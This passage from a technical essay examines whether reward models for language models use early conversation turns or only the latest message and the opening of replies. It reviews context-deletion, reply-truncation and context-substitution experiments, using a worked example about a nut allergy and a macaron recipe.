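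If the two versions of the macaron dialogue diverge at turn 2, their histories differ and $a(x)$ no longer cancels. The walnut pesto can now count against the version that contains it, but the label doesn't show which turn made the difference.

Suppose a model's score is the sum of its scores for turns 2, 4, 6 and 8, and version A leads version B by −0.5, 0.3, 0 and 1.0 points on these turns. The total lead is 0.8, so the loss is 0.37. The loss would be the same if A's entire lead came from turn 2 and the two versions scored equally on the other turns. A model could learn what each turn contributes from many pairs in which different turns go wrong, but this takes more data than labelling the turns directly.

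A reward model can also learn a shortcut from the user's messages. Li and colleagues create synthetic pairs in which a simulated user responds separately to each version. If the user sounds more annoyed in the worse one, a reward model could learn to detect annoyance instead of judging the assistant. This can't happen in a final-turn pair, because both versions contain the same user messages.

InterMT has both turn-level and conversation-level preference labels, which lets researchers compare them. Chen and colleagues found that modelling turn-level preferences worked better, and that models trained directly on conversation-level preferences often missed finer distinctions. But when they trained on one kind of label and tested on the other, transfer from conversation-level to turn-level labels was consistently easier than the reverse. They suggest that a user's overall preferences are more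 stable than reactions to single turns. Both results come from conversations with many images and may not hold for text.

Chen and colleagues observed that replies could score well individually while the conversation drifted in style or left out a crucial step. The language models they tested agreed with human annotators about 60% of the time on individual turns and markedly less on whole conversations, so collecting conversation-level labels from these models instead of people doesn't look promising.

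### Relevant context in HH-RLHF is concentrated near the end

How much a model could gain from the early turns depends on how often those turns matter. Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimated how often they do in HH-RLHF in *Lost in the Context*. They took the samples with more than 300 tokens of context and split each context into ten segments of equal length. They then showed GPT-4o the full context, the good and the bad reply, and one segment at a time, and asked it to explain its reasoning and answer yes or no on whether the segment was relevant to judging the replies. They checked its answers on a small labelled sample.

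They found relevant segments throughout the context, but with a clear tendency towards the end. The training and validation data both showed this pattern.

The method's segments don't follow turn boundaries. In a 400-token context, the last segment covers 40 tokens, which will often be most or all of the user's latest message. That message is relevant to almost any reply, so some of the concentration at the end is probably there only because the request comes last. The yes/no answers also count every relevant segment equally. In the macaron dialogue, turn 7 asks for macarons and turn 1 determines which reply is better, but each would count as one "yes". And since GPT-4o was told which reply was better, it may sometimes have marked a segment relevant because the segment could be used to justify the label.

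Dou and colleagues call the pattern normal for real conversations, but argue that it introduces a "catastrophic bias" into reward models by teaching them to neglect the context. The count describes only the data, so it can't show that training has this effect. A model trained on the same data could still learn to use an early fact when it matters.

Giving more weight to late turns is also often correct. *MultiTurnRoute* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to choose the best language model for each turn of a conversation, points out that some messages depend on several earlier turns while others start a new topic. Someone who describes COVID symptoms and then asks "what should I eat?" wants advice for a sick person. But if a user follows a long piece of code with an unrelated question, the code is mostly a distraction, and a reward model that weighted every turn equally would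 handle that case badly.

The right weight for turn 1 therefore depends on the request. If turn 7 had asked for a wine to go with the main course, the nut allergy would hardly matter, and the turns about the menu would matter more. A reward model can reasonably give turn 7 the most weight in both versions, as long as it still accounts for the allergy when the user requests macarons.

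## Experiments that delete the conversation history

To test whether a reward model uses the conversation history, researchers can delete the history and have the model score the same replies again. If its choices depend on the earlier turns, its accuracy should fall.

### Masking the context in HH-RLHF

Dou and colleagues trained a reward model on the 161,000 training pairs in HH-RLHF, starting from Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model from Meta. They then tested it on held-out pairs, deleting more and more of the context from the beginning while keeping both replies whole. In the macaron dialogue, this would delete the allergy first and the request for macarons last.

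Since chance is 50%, what matters is how much of the accuracy above that survives:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{accuracy after deletion} - 50}{72.0 - 50}$$

| Context deleted | Tokens left of 160 | Accuracy | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 72.0% | 100% |
| 50% | 80 | 71.88% | 99% |
| 90% | 16 | 68.48% | 84% |
| 97% | 5 | 61.84% | 54% |

The second column assumes a context of 160 tokens, which appears to be the average in the version of HH-RLHF that *RLHF Workflow* (2024) describes. "Can you give me a recipe for French macarons?" is about ten tokens long, so the 90% cut would leave it intact in an average conversation. The 97% cut would leave only something like "for French macarons?" Deleting the first 144 tokens lowers accuracy by 3.5 points, and deleting the next 11 lowers it by another 6.6. The second drop is probably larger because the 97% cut reaches the latest user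 message, which the model does use.

Dou and colleagues conclude that the model has learned a shortcut and often relies mainly on the reply. The 61.84% accuracy with about five tokens of context left partly supports this, because most of it must come from the replies. But the steep drop at the end is evidence against the stronger claim that the model ignores the context altogether. The context that has little effect is mostly the text before the latest message.

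These token counts are averages. The last 3% of a 600-token context is 18 tokens, which is enough for a short request, but a long final message would start losing text much earlier. By the earlier estimate, about a quarter of HH-RLHF pairs have a single user message as their context. For those pairs, the 50% cut deletes half of the request, yet overall accuracy hardly changed. Perhaps the second half of a request is usually enough to judge the replies, or the reward model can infer the request from them.

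### Removing the question from a mathematics problem

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, went further and deleted the entire question. Their reward models score solutions to mathematics problems and are trained on "correct" and "incorrect" labels instead of preference pairs. For each question, the researchers sampled 32 solutions and measured how much the scores changed when they removed part of the input. Removing the question generally changed the scores least. Removing all the solution steps and leaving only the final answer changed them most.

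They also tested best-of-N selection. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved across four benchmarks. The Skywork reward model, with 1.5 billion parameters, chose among 16 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The Llama reward model, with 8 billion parameters, chose among 8 solutions from a much weaker model.

| What the reward model received | Skywork, best of 16 | Llama, best of 8 |
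|---|---|---|
| No reward model, one solution | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 35.2 |
| No question | 66.1 | 32.2 |
| No first half of the steps | 65.5 | 32.2 |
| No second half of the steps | 64.6 | 32.6 |

Without the question, the gain from selecting solutions with the Skywork model falls from 2.1 points to 1.7. With only four solutions to choose from, it falls from 1.8 to 0.9, so the result is not very stable. The Llama model's gain is larger and falls from 10.4 points to 7.4. Removing the question lowers this model's gain about as much as removing half of the solution, which doesn't fit Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the question matters little.

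The solution may also restate most of the deleted question, as when it begins "Anna has 12 apples and gives away 5". The Llama model clearly does use the question when there is one. When the researchers paired solutions with questions from other problems, its selections scored 24.0, slightly worse than using no reward model.

A reply can restate information from a deleted turn. If a reply about cookies opens with "Since you mentioned a nut allergy", the allergy is still in the reward model's input after turn 1 is deleted. The experiment then underestimates how much that information affects the score.

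### What a small average drop can hide

The small drop in average accuracy on HH-RLHF could mean that the model ignores early turns, or that few labels depend on them.

Average accuracy on this dataset can't distinguish a model that never uses the early turns from one that uses them in the rare cases where they matter. Suppose 10% of the pairs depend on something in the first half of the context, and model A never uses it. Deleting that half leaves A's accuracy at 72%. Now suppose only 0.5% of the pairs depend on the first half, and model B does use it, with 72% accuracy on those pairs before the cut and 50% after. B's overall accuracy falls by 0.005 × 22 = 0.11 points, to 71.89%, which is close to the 71.88% that Dou and colleagues measured.

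The data of Bai and colleagues is known to have noisy labels, which shrink the measured drop further. If a fifth of the labels were wrong at random, a true drop of one point would appear as 0.6 points.

Gains and losses can also cancel out. HH-RLHF has about 8,500 held-out pairs, so a drop of 0.12 points is a net loss of about ten correct pairs. Hundreds of pairs could have changed from right to wrong if almost as many changed from wrong to right.

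*OSReward* (2026) reports both the change in accuracy and the share of verdicts that flipped, but for a different task. It tests models that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer, using screenshots and a text record of the agent's reasoning and actions. Deleting the text record lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average but flipped 22.7% of the verdicts. Since each verdict is either right or wrong, about 15% of all verdicts must have changed from right to wrong and about 8% from wrong to right. Deleting only the reasoning and keeping the actions lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points, although 11.6% of the verdicts flipped.

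The history matters in this task, especially on the web, where the last few screenshots often don't show what the agent typed. But it describes the behavior being judged, so it is closer to a reply than to a user's earlier messages. Researchers studying reward models should report flipped choices and changes in the score gap as well as accuracy.

### Old turns are often irrelevant

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, had four language models answer the later user messages in 350 real conversations of 5 to 10 exchanges, giving them different amounts of the history. GPT-5 compared each answer with one written from the full history. Three of the four models gave answers of comparable quality when they had only the previous exchange and the current message, but all four did clearly worse when they had only the current message.

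"Comparable" was a fairly loose standard that allowed a gap of up to ten percentage points between the confidence intervals. Still, the result has a plausible explanation, since Huang and colleagues classified 36.4% of the later user messages as self-contained, and many follow-ups gave enough detail for a model to start from scratch. Old replies could even make new ones worse. In one conversation, a user received code for one method and then asked for another, and the model carried over a setting that introduced a bug.

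These experiments test models that write replies, but if the latest exchange usually contains what a good reply needs, a reward model could probably also lose the older turns with little effect on its average accuracy. GPT-5, which judged the replies, might have overlooked early facts, and that would make short histories look better than they are. One of the researchers checked 80 of its verdicts on quality and agreed with 74. GPT-5 also caught at least one reply that broke an earlier requirement about which hard drives to reserve for backups.

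Which text a cut removes can matter more than how much it removes. *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (2026) tested two judges on 180 multiple-choice questions with synthetic conversation histories. The judges did about as well with 5% of the text, filtered for relevance, as with the full history, and they did 15.6 points better with the right 1%. In HH-RLHF, Dou and colleagues kept the last part of the context regardless of what it contained. For the macaron dialogue, keeping only turns 1 and 7 would make the context very short and lose almost nothing important.

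The masking experiment also used short conversations. In an average HH-RLHF context, even the 90% cut deletes only about 144 tokens. The same cut would delete over a thousand words from MultiChallenge conversations, and we can't infer from the HH-RLHF accuracies how much a reward model's accuracy would fall without those words.

### Deleting text at test time or training without it

Dou and colleagues trained their reward model on full contexts. After a severe cut, it was scoring conversations that began mid-sentence, which were probably rare in its training data. Part of the fall to 61.84% may come from this unfamiliar format. A model trained on replies alone might do better, because it would have learned to get as much information from them as possible.

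Deleting text at test time measures how much a particular reward model relies on it. Training new models without the text instead measures how well they can do when they never have it. A reward model might rely little on turn 1 even though a better-trained one could benefit from it.

In an early paper, *A Study on Dialogue Reward Prediction for Open-Ended Conversational Agents*, Cuayáhuitl, Ryu and colleagues (2018) trained a separate small neural network for each length of history they tested. They started with about 18,000 casual conversations between people and made worse versions by replacing one speaker's replies with random ones from other conversations. Each genuine reply added 1 to a conversation's score and each random one subtracted 1. The networks learned to predict this score from 1, 3, 5, 10, 25 or 50 sentences of history.

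The predictions correlated weakly with the true scores when the model saw 1 or 3 sentences of history, moderately at 5, and strongly at 10 or more, with the best result at 25. The score is a sum over all turns, so early turns count by definition, which may be why this looks like the opposite of the HH-RLHF result. The random replies also always began at the first turn. The conversations averaged about seven turns per speaker, or roughly 15 messages, so 25 sentences would often cover the whole conversation. That may be why 50 sentences did not improve the predictions further. Cuayáhuitl and colleagues showed that a model can learn from a long history when the labels depend on it, but their networks were far smaller than today's reward models and did not compare two final replies.

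### Deleting the turn that decides the label

A better test would use only preference pairs in which one early turn determines the better reply, as in the macaron pair. Researchers would score each pair with the full context, then delete the deciding turn and score it again. In a separate run, they would instead delete an irrelevant turn of similar length and position, such as a message about the seating. If both deletions lowered accuracy equally, the drop would probably come from disrupting the conversation rather than from losing the information in the deciding turn.

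A deletion test requires a record of which turn matters in each pair. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark based on long real-world conversations, has such a record for the replies it asks models to write. Its tests compare a model that gets the necessary earlier messages with one that gets only the last three or ten. Changing the heading above the messages alone shifted the use of memory by 10 to 14 points, so a deletion test should keep the template and role markers the same.

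Researchers can also generate suitable pairs. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models write pairs of conversations, one of which contains a single flaw in a known turn. In one type of flaw, the user gives an instruction early on and the assistant breaks it later. A separate model checked that the intended flaw was present and was the only one. Tang and colleagues used the pairs to test generative judges. The two conversations in each pair differ throughout, whereas a deletion test of reward models would need the same context followed by two final replies, one of which breaks the instruction.

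The replies should not mention the early fact, since that would restore what the deletion removed. The reward model also shouldn't be able to identify the right reply from general quality alone. *RMGAP* (2026) offers a way to prevent this. It uses four replies in different styles and, for each one, a prompt written to make it the right reply, so no reply is best under every prompt. The three Skywork reward models in its results averaged between 65% and 70%.

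For the macaron dialogue, this would mean adding a second context in which turn 1 says that the guests love almonds and everything else stays the same, so the almond recipe becomes the better reply. A model that judges only the replies scores the same one higher in both contexts, so it is right in one of the two, for 50% accuracy. Deleting turn 1 makes the two contexts identical, so any model that scores each conversation separately also gets 50%, leaving ties aside. Any accuracy above 50% with the full context must therefore come from turn 1.

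If a model scores 50% even with the full context, researchers could test for turn-position bias by moving the mention of the allergy into turn 7, next to the request. A model that then chooses correctly can apply the fact but didn't use it when it appeared earlier in the conversation.

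## Experiments that cut the end of the reply

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) shortened conversations from the end instead of deleting the history. They kept the whole context but only the opening part of the chosen and rejected replies, then trained reward models on the result. Models trained on the first half of each reply did about as well as models trained on full replies, and in one case better.

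### Reward models trained on half of each reply

The size of the cut depends on each reply's length. In the macaron pair, a 50% cut would keep all 900 tokens of context, plus the first 150 tokens of the cookie reply or the first 175 of the almond recipe. Unlike accidental truncation by software, this kind of cut can never remove a whole reply.

Qi and colleagues trained reward models from Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model, with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. They tested the models on RewardBench, a collection of preference pairs on chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. They cut short only the training data, so the models scored complete replies at test time. The table shows the models' overall accuracy in percent.

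| Training data | Full replies | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 80K | 75.85 | 75.88 | 76.35 | 70.00 | 69.92 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.91 | 73.27 | 71.94 | 70.18 | 63.55 |
| RLHFlow, a mixture of about 80,000 pairs | 65.96 | 72.16 | 69.71 | 62.44 | 55.62 |
| SHP, replies written by people | 70.08 | 70.56 | 69.89 | 68.82 | 67.12 |

The gains come almost entirely from the reasoning category. Training on the first 40% of each Skywork reply raises reasoning accuracy from 70.4% to 81.0% but lowers chat accuracy from 80.7% to 70.4%. Training on the first third lowers chat accuracy further, to 58.7%. On the RLHFlow data, cutting replies by 50% raises reasoning accuracy from 59.8% to 83.7% and slightly lowers chat and safety accuracy. The Skywork model therefore learned something useful for ordinary chat from the second half of the replies.

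The reasoning gains are also hard to explain, because a mistake in a solution often comes late, where the cut can remove it. On the RLHFlow data, the gains nearly disappear at the 33% cut, where accuracy falls back to 62.5%. A rise of 24 points followed by a fall of 21 could be due to unstable training, and the paper gives only one figure per condition, without error bars. The overall scores also aren't plain averages of the four categories. A plain average would put the UltraFeedback model trained on half replies 1.5 points ahead of the one trained on full replies, but the reported total puts it 0.6 points behind. I would not draw conclusions from differences of a point or less in this table.

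Qi and colleagues also trained separate models for the four qualities that UltraFeedback rates. Average accuracy was 88% with full replies, 88.25% with half, 79.5% with a fifth and 70.5% with a tenth. With only the first tenth of each reply, the models therefore kept 54% of their above-chance accuracy. When replies were cut to a fifth, accuracy fell most for instruction following, from 91% to 74%, perhaps because many instructions apply to the whole reply. The paper is unclear about whether the test replies were also shortened.

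### The tuned model differs from its starting model mostly in early tokens

The pattern is similar for DPO. Qi and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the Skywork data and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares its answers with a baseline's. Its win rate, adjusted for answer length, was 21.45% before tuning, 24.90% after tuning on full replies and 25.19% after tuning on the first half of each reply. Tuning on only the first quarter gave no benefit, with a win rate of 21.13%.

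They also measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between an existing DPO model and its reference model at each token. This divergence is larger the more the two models' next-token probabilities differ. It was high at the start of a reply and then fell steeply. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, found the same decline in DPO versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral-NeMo.

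This doesn't necessarily mean that the preference data differ mostly in their openings. At each position, both models continue the same text, which becomes more predictable as it goes on. Shao and colleagues found that the probability of the next token rises to as much as 0.9 late in a reply. When both models give the same token a probability that high, their predictions can't differ much, whatever their training data contained.

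In a second, more informative experiment, Qi and colleagues let the DPO model write the first tokens of a reply and the reference model write the rest. At the same divergence from the reference model, these replies scored higher than replies from a blend of the two models. A good opening evidently helps the reference model continue well. But a reward model scores a finished reply, whose ending may be worse than its opening suggests.

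### Why the opening might be enough

One possible reason is that refusals and tone are apparent from the start of a reply. If one reply begins "I can't help with that" and the other begins with instructions, a reward model can often identify the better one within a few tokens. Some factual answers also appear at the start. In an example from Qi and colleagues, a user asks whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger, and each reply answers in its first sentence.

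Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this explanation in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Their method, POET, cuts the longer reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one. On safety data, POET raised a DPO-tuned Mistral model's share of safe answers from 45.2% to 82.1%. They attribute this gain to refusals being recognisable from the start, but the method also makes the two replies equally long.

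Length could itself explain much of the effect in DPO, whose score is a sum over tokens. Suppose every token adds the same amount $\delta$ to the score. The almond recipe has 350 tokens and the cookie reply has 300, so the recipe's advantage from length alone is

$$350\delta - 300\delta = 50\delta$$

A 50% cut reduces this advantage to $25\delta$, and cutting both replies to 300 tokens removes it. SimPO, a variant of DPO, averages over tokens instead of summing, so the advantage never arises.

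Xiao and colleagues compared several treatments on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

| Treatment of the replies | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Full replies | 12.9 | 20.0 |
| First half of each reply | 17.2 | 17.0 |
| Longer reply cut to the shorter one's length (POET) | 24.7 | 24.2 |
| Random subset of tokens (SamPO) | 22.4 | 19.6 |
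| More weight on early tokens (D²PO) | 15.1 | 12.5 |

For DPO, a random subset of tokens gives 9.5 of the 11.8 points that POET gains, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on keeping the opening. Halving the replies helps DPO but hurts SimPO, which also fits the length explanation. POET still improves SimPO by 4.2 points, though, so the simple length explanation is incomplete.

Shao and colleagues propose D²PO, which multiplies the contribution of the token at position $t$ by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.98$, a token at position 200 has less than 2% of the first token's weight. In their own tests, D²PO beat DPO by 5.9 to 8.8 points on AlpacaEval 2, much more than the 2.2 points Xiao and colleagues found.

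These results are inconclusive for reward models. Their linear layer produces a single number, so extra tokens don't automatically add to the score, although a model can still learn to favour long replies. A proportional cut also leaves the almond recipe about 17% longer than the cookie reply. Qi and colleagues did not train reward models on replies of equal length, which would be a fairer test.

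They also suggest that late text adds noise, which a cut removes. This is plausible if the endings differ in ways unrelated to the label. But a cut doesn't correct a wrong label, and it can make a correct one wrong by removing the text that decided it. Xiao and colleagues had models complete the shortened replies and found that the original ranking held in 91.4% to 98.5% of pairs, depending on the data. In a comparison using SimPO, POET improved the win rate by 2.0 and 2.9 points where at least 98.5% of rankings held, but lowered it by 2.8 points where only 93.8% did.

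Qi and colleagues didn't directly test any of these three explanations, but they did test whether the effect occurs because the replies were written by language models, which produce text from left to right. The SHP results make that unlikely to be the whole explanation, since people wrote those replies and chose between them. SHP is also a useful check because most Skywork labels come from an earlier reward model.

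### Replies whose deciding text comes late

A cut can remove the only difference between two replies. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* gives the example of a request for the first ten Fibonacci numbers. One reply is correct, and the other has 10 instead of 8 as the seventh number. If a 50% cut keeps five numbers, both replies read "0, 1, 1, 2, 3", and the model learns nothing from the pair.

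The same paper measures how much the first half of a reply reveals in the Skywork data. It adds loss terms that train the model's output at every token to predict the final score. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, then picked the better reply 88.9% of the time from the first halves and 93.6% from the full replies, which supports the finding that openings in this dataset are informative. Ordinary reward models were right only 48% to 60% of the time at the halfway token. Their final score may still draw on the opening, but they don't reliably score unfinished replies.

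Long replies provide evidence in the other direction. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) planted false statements or harmful content in replies of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They put a correct or harmless counterpart at the same place in the chosen reply, so that mainly the position varied. A Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters detected the errors more accurately when they were towards the end of the reply. GPT-4o, used as a generative judge, was least accurate when they were in the middle.

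These results are compatible with those of Qi and colleagues. The openings of the replies in a dataset can be enough to predict most labels, while a model trained on full replies is more sensitive to errors near the end. Huang and colleagues suggest that such models learn to focus on the later part of the input because the two conversations in a pair begin with the same prompt. They did not test this explanation.

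Cuts may also do more damage in mathematics. Xu and colleagues found that reward models ranked solutions quite differently when reasoning steps were missing. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that, early in training on mathematical reasoning, the gap between chosen and rejected solutions was concentrated in the middle and later parts. Training then refined the early steps, and finally the last few. The location of the signal can therefore depend on the stage of training as well as the task.

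Qi and colleagues warn that training on shortened replies may improve benchmark results while moving models further from what people value. Suppose a reply to the macaron request begins by acknowledging the nut allergy and offering meringue cookies, but its last step is to sprinkle them with chopped almonds. A reward model that relied on the opening would score this reply highly. An assistant trained with that model could learn to acknowledge allergies without avoiding nuts.

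### Early tokens are not early turns

The finding that early tokens of the reply carry much of the signal is not evidence of a bias towards the start of the conversation. A 40% cut would keep all seven turns of the macaron context and the first 120 or 140 tokens of the reply, so it would not test whether turn 1 counts for more or less than turn 7.

The training data, Skywork and UltraFeedback, was also almost entirely single-turn, so leaving the context whole usually meant keeping one user message.

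A reward model could therefore rely mainly on the opening of the final reply and also neglect early turns. If it judged the macaron replies by their first 100 tokens and ignored everything before turn 7, neither deleting turn 1 nor cutting the end of the replies would change its choice. Another model could take the allergy into account correctly and still need only the opening of the cookie reply, where the assistant explains that macarons contain almond flour. Cutting the end of the replies would not distinguish these two models.

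To separate the two effects, researchers would have to vary both positions independently, for example by putting the allergy in turn 1 or turn 7 and the unsafe ingredient in the first or last line of the reply. If moving the allergy changed the score gap, the model would have a turn-position bias. If moving the ingredient changed it, the model would be sensitive to position within the reply.

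## Experiments that change the context and keep the reply

Deleting the history shows how much a reward model depends on it, while changing the history shows whether the score moves when a good reply becomes a bad one. For example, if turn 1 of the macaron dialogue says that the guests love almonds instead of mentioning a nut allergy, a model that uses turn 1 has to change its ranking.

A well-designed substitution gives a pair a known right answer, which a deletion may not do. Substitution also avoids the problem of replies that restate a deleted fact, because a reply that mentions the allergy then contradicts turn 1.

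Some researchers score one reply under two contexts, and others score two replies under both contexts and check whether the ranking changes. Scores for a single reply are harder to interpret because, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out, Bradley–Terry training does not determine how much the context adds to every score. If the new context raised all scores, a reply that had become worse could keep its old score even though the model had penalized it.

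### Two conversations edited by hand

Dou and colleagues rewrote parts of conversations so that the reply no longer fit, then scored the same reply again with their HH-RLHF reward model. They present two cases.

In one example, a user who is planning to switch to a plant-based diet asks for tips. The reply suggests meal prepping, new recipes and a variety of whole foods, and scores 3.06. In the edited version, the user is switching for ethical and environmental reasons and ends by asking how else to reduce their environmental impact. The same reply scores 2.91. Dou and colleagues also trained a version of the model to attend more to the context, and it gave the reply 2.89 in the original conversation and 1.57 in the edited one.

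The ordinary model clearly missed something, but the edit also changed the latest message, so what it missed may not have been an early turn. The reply is less helpful after the edit but still partly on topic, since it is about plant-based eating.

The other case is closer to the macaron dialogue. In turn 3, a user shopping for a laptop says it is mainly for work and browsing the web. In turn 7, the user asks for laptops "suitable for everyday office work", and the reply, which lists three gaming laptops, scores 1.52. Dou and colleagues then changed turn 7 to "Can you recommend a few more laptops?" and left turn 3 unchanged. The score rose to 2.36, although the gaming laptops still don't suit this user.

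The model apparently penalised the gaming laptops more when the latest message mentioned office work than when only turn 3 did. A turn-position bias could explain this, but the new request is also vaguer, which might raise the score of any list of laptops. To rule this out, Dou and colleagues would have had to score a list of office laptops under both versions and compare the gap between the two lists in each. Two hand-picked cases also can't show how common the effect is.

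### Preferences that reverse with the context

An earlier dataset tests ranking on a much larger scale. In 2024, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, released more than 20,000 examples of what they call reasonable preference reversal (RPR). Each prompt has two replies and two added contexts, and switching the context reverses which reply is better. For example, a user asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. Under one context, the essay should give verified nutritional and historical facts, and under the other it should cover the economic impact on the food industry.

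A model that ignores the added context can therefore score only 50%. Pitis and colleagues tested a reward model built on Mistral-7B with and without the context, along with a version they had fine-tuned on reversal data. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Test data | No added context | With context | With context, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPR, short criteria | 51.0 | 86.7 | 98.5 |
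| Multifaceted Bench, system prompts | 51.6 | 67.9 | 78.7 |
| RewardBench | 81.8 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| Chatbot Arena | 77.6 | 85.9 | 90.9 |

The ordinary model did use the context. Whenever it made the same choice in both contexts of a pair, it got one of the two wrong, so an accuracy of 86.7% means that it reversed its choice correctly in at least 73% of pairs. On RewardBench, by contrast, it was right 81.8% of the time without any added context. A high score on such a benchmark is weak evidence that a model would change its choice when it should.

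Dou and colleagues ran their HH-RLHF model on the same dataset and got a much worse result. When the context changed, the model correctly reversed its preference in only 19% of cases and kept it in the other 81%, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 60%.

The two models differ in their base model and probably in their training data, and the kind of context may also matter. RPR has short criteria, such as "considers the economic impact", and longer scenarios, such as a student preparing for a business studies competition. With a scenario, the model must work out the criterion itself. Pitis and colleagues found that models did better with criteria than with scenarios. The 86.7% is for criteria, while Dou and colleagues refer to changed scenarios. Mentioning an allergy in turn 1 is more like a scenario, because the model has to infer that almond flour is now a problem.

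GPT-4 Turbo generated the dataset, and Pitis and colleagues deliberately made the right choice fairly easy once the context is known. The context also comes with a single prompt, whereas the allergy in the macaron dialogue is six turns away from the final request. The results therefore show that an ordinary reward model can follow a stated criterion, but they don't show whether it can find one in a long history. The gains from fine-tuning suggest that having too few suitable training pairs is part of the problem.

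### The part of the score that doesn't depend on the prompt

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, divide a reward model's score into two parts. The prompt-free reward depends only on the reply and stays the same whatever the prompt. The prompt-related reward is the rest. For a pair of replies, the gap between the scores divides in the same way:

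$$\Delta r = \Delta r_{\text{related}} + \Delta r_{\text{free}}$$

To find the prompt-free gap, Mao and colleagues consider the prompts $x$ that could have led to the two replies. Once they subtract the prompt-free gap, the model should on average have no preference between the replies until it knows the prompt:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x) - \Delta r_{\text{free}}\big)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

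This condition comes from information theory. The preference implied by the prompt-related part should contain as much information as possible, but none about the prompt-free preference.

Suppose that, in the macaron pair, the cookies score 0.8 points higher than the almond recipe when turn 1 mentions the allergy and 2.2 points lower when it says the guests love almonds. If both contexts are equally likely, the prompt-free gap is the midpoint, −0.7, and the prompt-related gaps are 1.5 and −1.5. The two sigmoids, $\sigma(1.5)$ and $\sigma(-1.5)$, average to one half. A model that ignored turn 1 might have a gap of −0.7 in both contexts, which would give it the same prompt-free gap but a prompt-related gap of zero.

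With many prompts there is no such shortcut, so an algorithm finds the value by binary search. It guesses a prompt-free gap, computes the average, and then raises the guess if the average is above one half or lowers it if the average is below. The algorithm draws prompts from the dataset and gives more weight to those that make the two replies more probable. These weights don't depend on the reward model, so Mao and colleagues need to compute them only once per dataset. The method doesn't require a second reward model.

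### What happens to the gap when the prompt changes

Mao and colleagues took QRM-Llama3-8B, an existing reward model, and two of the datasets on which it was trained. They replaced the prompt for each pair of replies with randomly chosen prompts and measured the gap between the replies' scores again. The gaps still centred on their original values. Mao and colleagues also use a hypothetical example, not a measurement, to show how this could lead to wrong rankings. The model in the example has the right gap for every training pair, but when the prompts are swapped it keeps the old ranking even where the correct one has reversed.

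It is not clear from this result that the model made mistakes. If the macaron pair appears under a question about changing a tyre, both replies are useless, and there may be no correct ranking. The model could reasonably keep scoring the better-written one higher. The pairs also came from the model's training data, so it may have partly memorised which reply was better.

### Training on pairs with a small prompt-free gap

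Mao and colleagues use the prompt-free gap to decide which pairs to train on. At each step, the algorithm splits a batch of pairs into two groups by gap and updates the model only on the group with small or negative gaps. If the model already scores the chosen reply higher whatever the prompt, another update on that pair might only strengthen the bias. The algorithm returns the remaining pairs to the pool, because their gaps may change as the model learns.

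They tested this on two deliberately distorted versions of SHP with a one-billion-parameter model. In one version, the longer reply was the better one in 80% of pairs. Prioritising pairs raised average RewardBench accuracy from 50.6% to 55.8%.

For the other version, Mao and colleagues copied half of the original pairs and added a sentence to each copy asking for a reply that was as long or as short as possible. This made the previously worse reply the better one, so they swapped the labels. Accuracy was 46.4% with ordinary training on this mixture, 51.6% with prioritised training, and 52.0% with training without the added pairs. Prioritised training therefore recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, but it did so by training mainly on the original pairs, so the result doesn't show that the model learned to follow the added sentence.

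The gains were larger on ordinary data. With 300,000 pairs from a larger RLHFlow mixture, average RewardBench accuracy rose from 72% to 82% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 66% to 75% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. RRM, a method that adds artificial prompt–reply pairs to the training data, reached 77% with Llama and 70% with Mistral.

Mao and colleagues also used their reward models to select DPO training data for an assistant, which they tested on MT-Bench, where each conversation has two user turns. The assistant's score rose from 7.83 to 8.44 on the first turn and from 6.51 to 8.03 on the second. The larger gain on the second turn would fit a reward model that uses context better. But MT-Bench tests the assistant, and neither it nor RewardBench tests whether the reward model changes its ranking when the context changes.

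Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, also try to make the prompt matter more. They train a decoder to predict a numerical representation of the prompt from the reply, assuming that this is easier when the reply addresses the prompt. They include the difference between the two replies' prediction errors in the Bradley–Terry loss, which gives more weight to pairs whose better reply predicts the prompt well. For Gemma-2-9B, this raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%.

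The decoder picked the original reply over a stylistic rewrite up to 87.7% of the time, but it did no better than chance at telling chosen replies from rejected ones. By this measure, both replies in a typical preference pair are about equally on-topic, so checking the topic doesn't help rank them.

It can even favor the wrong reply. Lu and colleagues noticed that refusals of harmful requests can look off-topic, so they switch off the extra term when the chosen reply fits the prompt much worse than the rejected one. The cookie reply might cause a similar problem, since it withholds the macaron recipe the user asked for.

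### Scoring replies under other prompts

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's substitution experiments seem to support the opposite conclusion. They used the HelpSteer2 validation set, which has 519 prompts with two replies each. They scored every reply under its own prompt, under four random prompts from the same set and under a generic instruction such as "Please respond."

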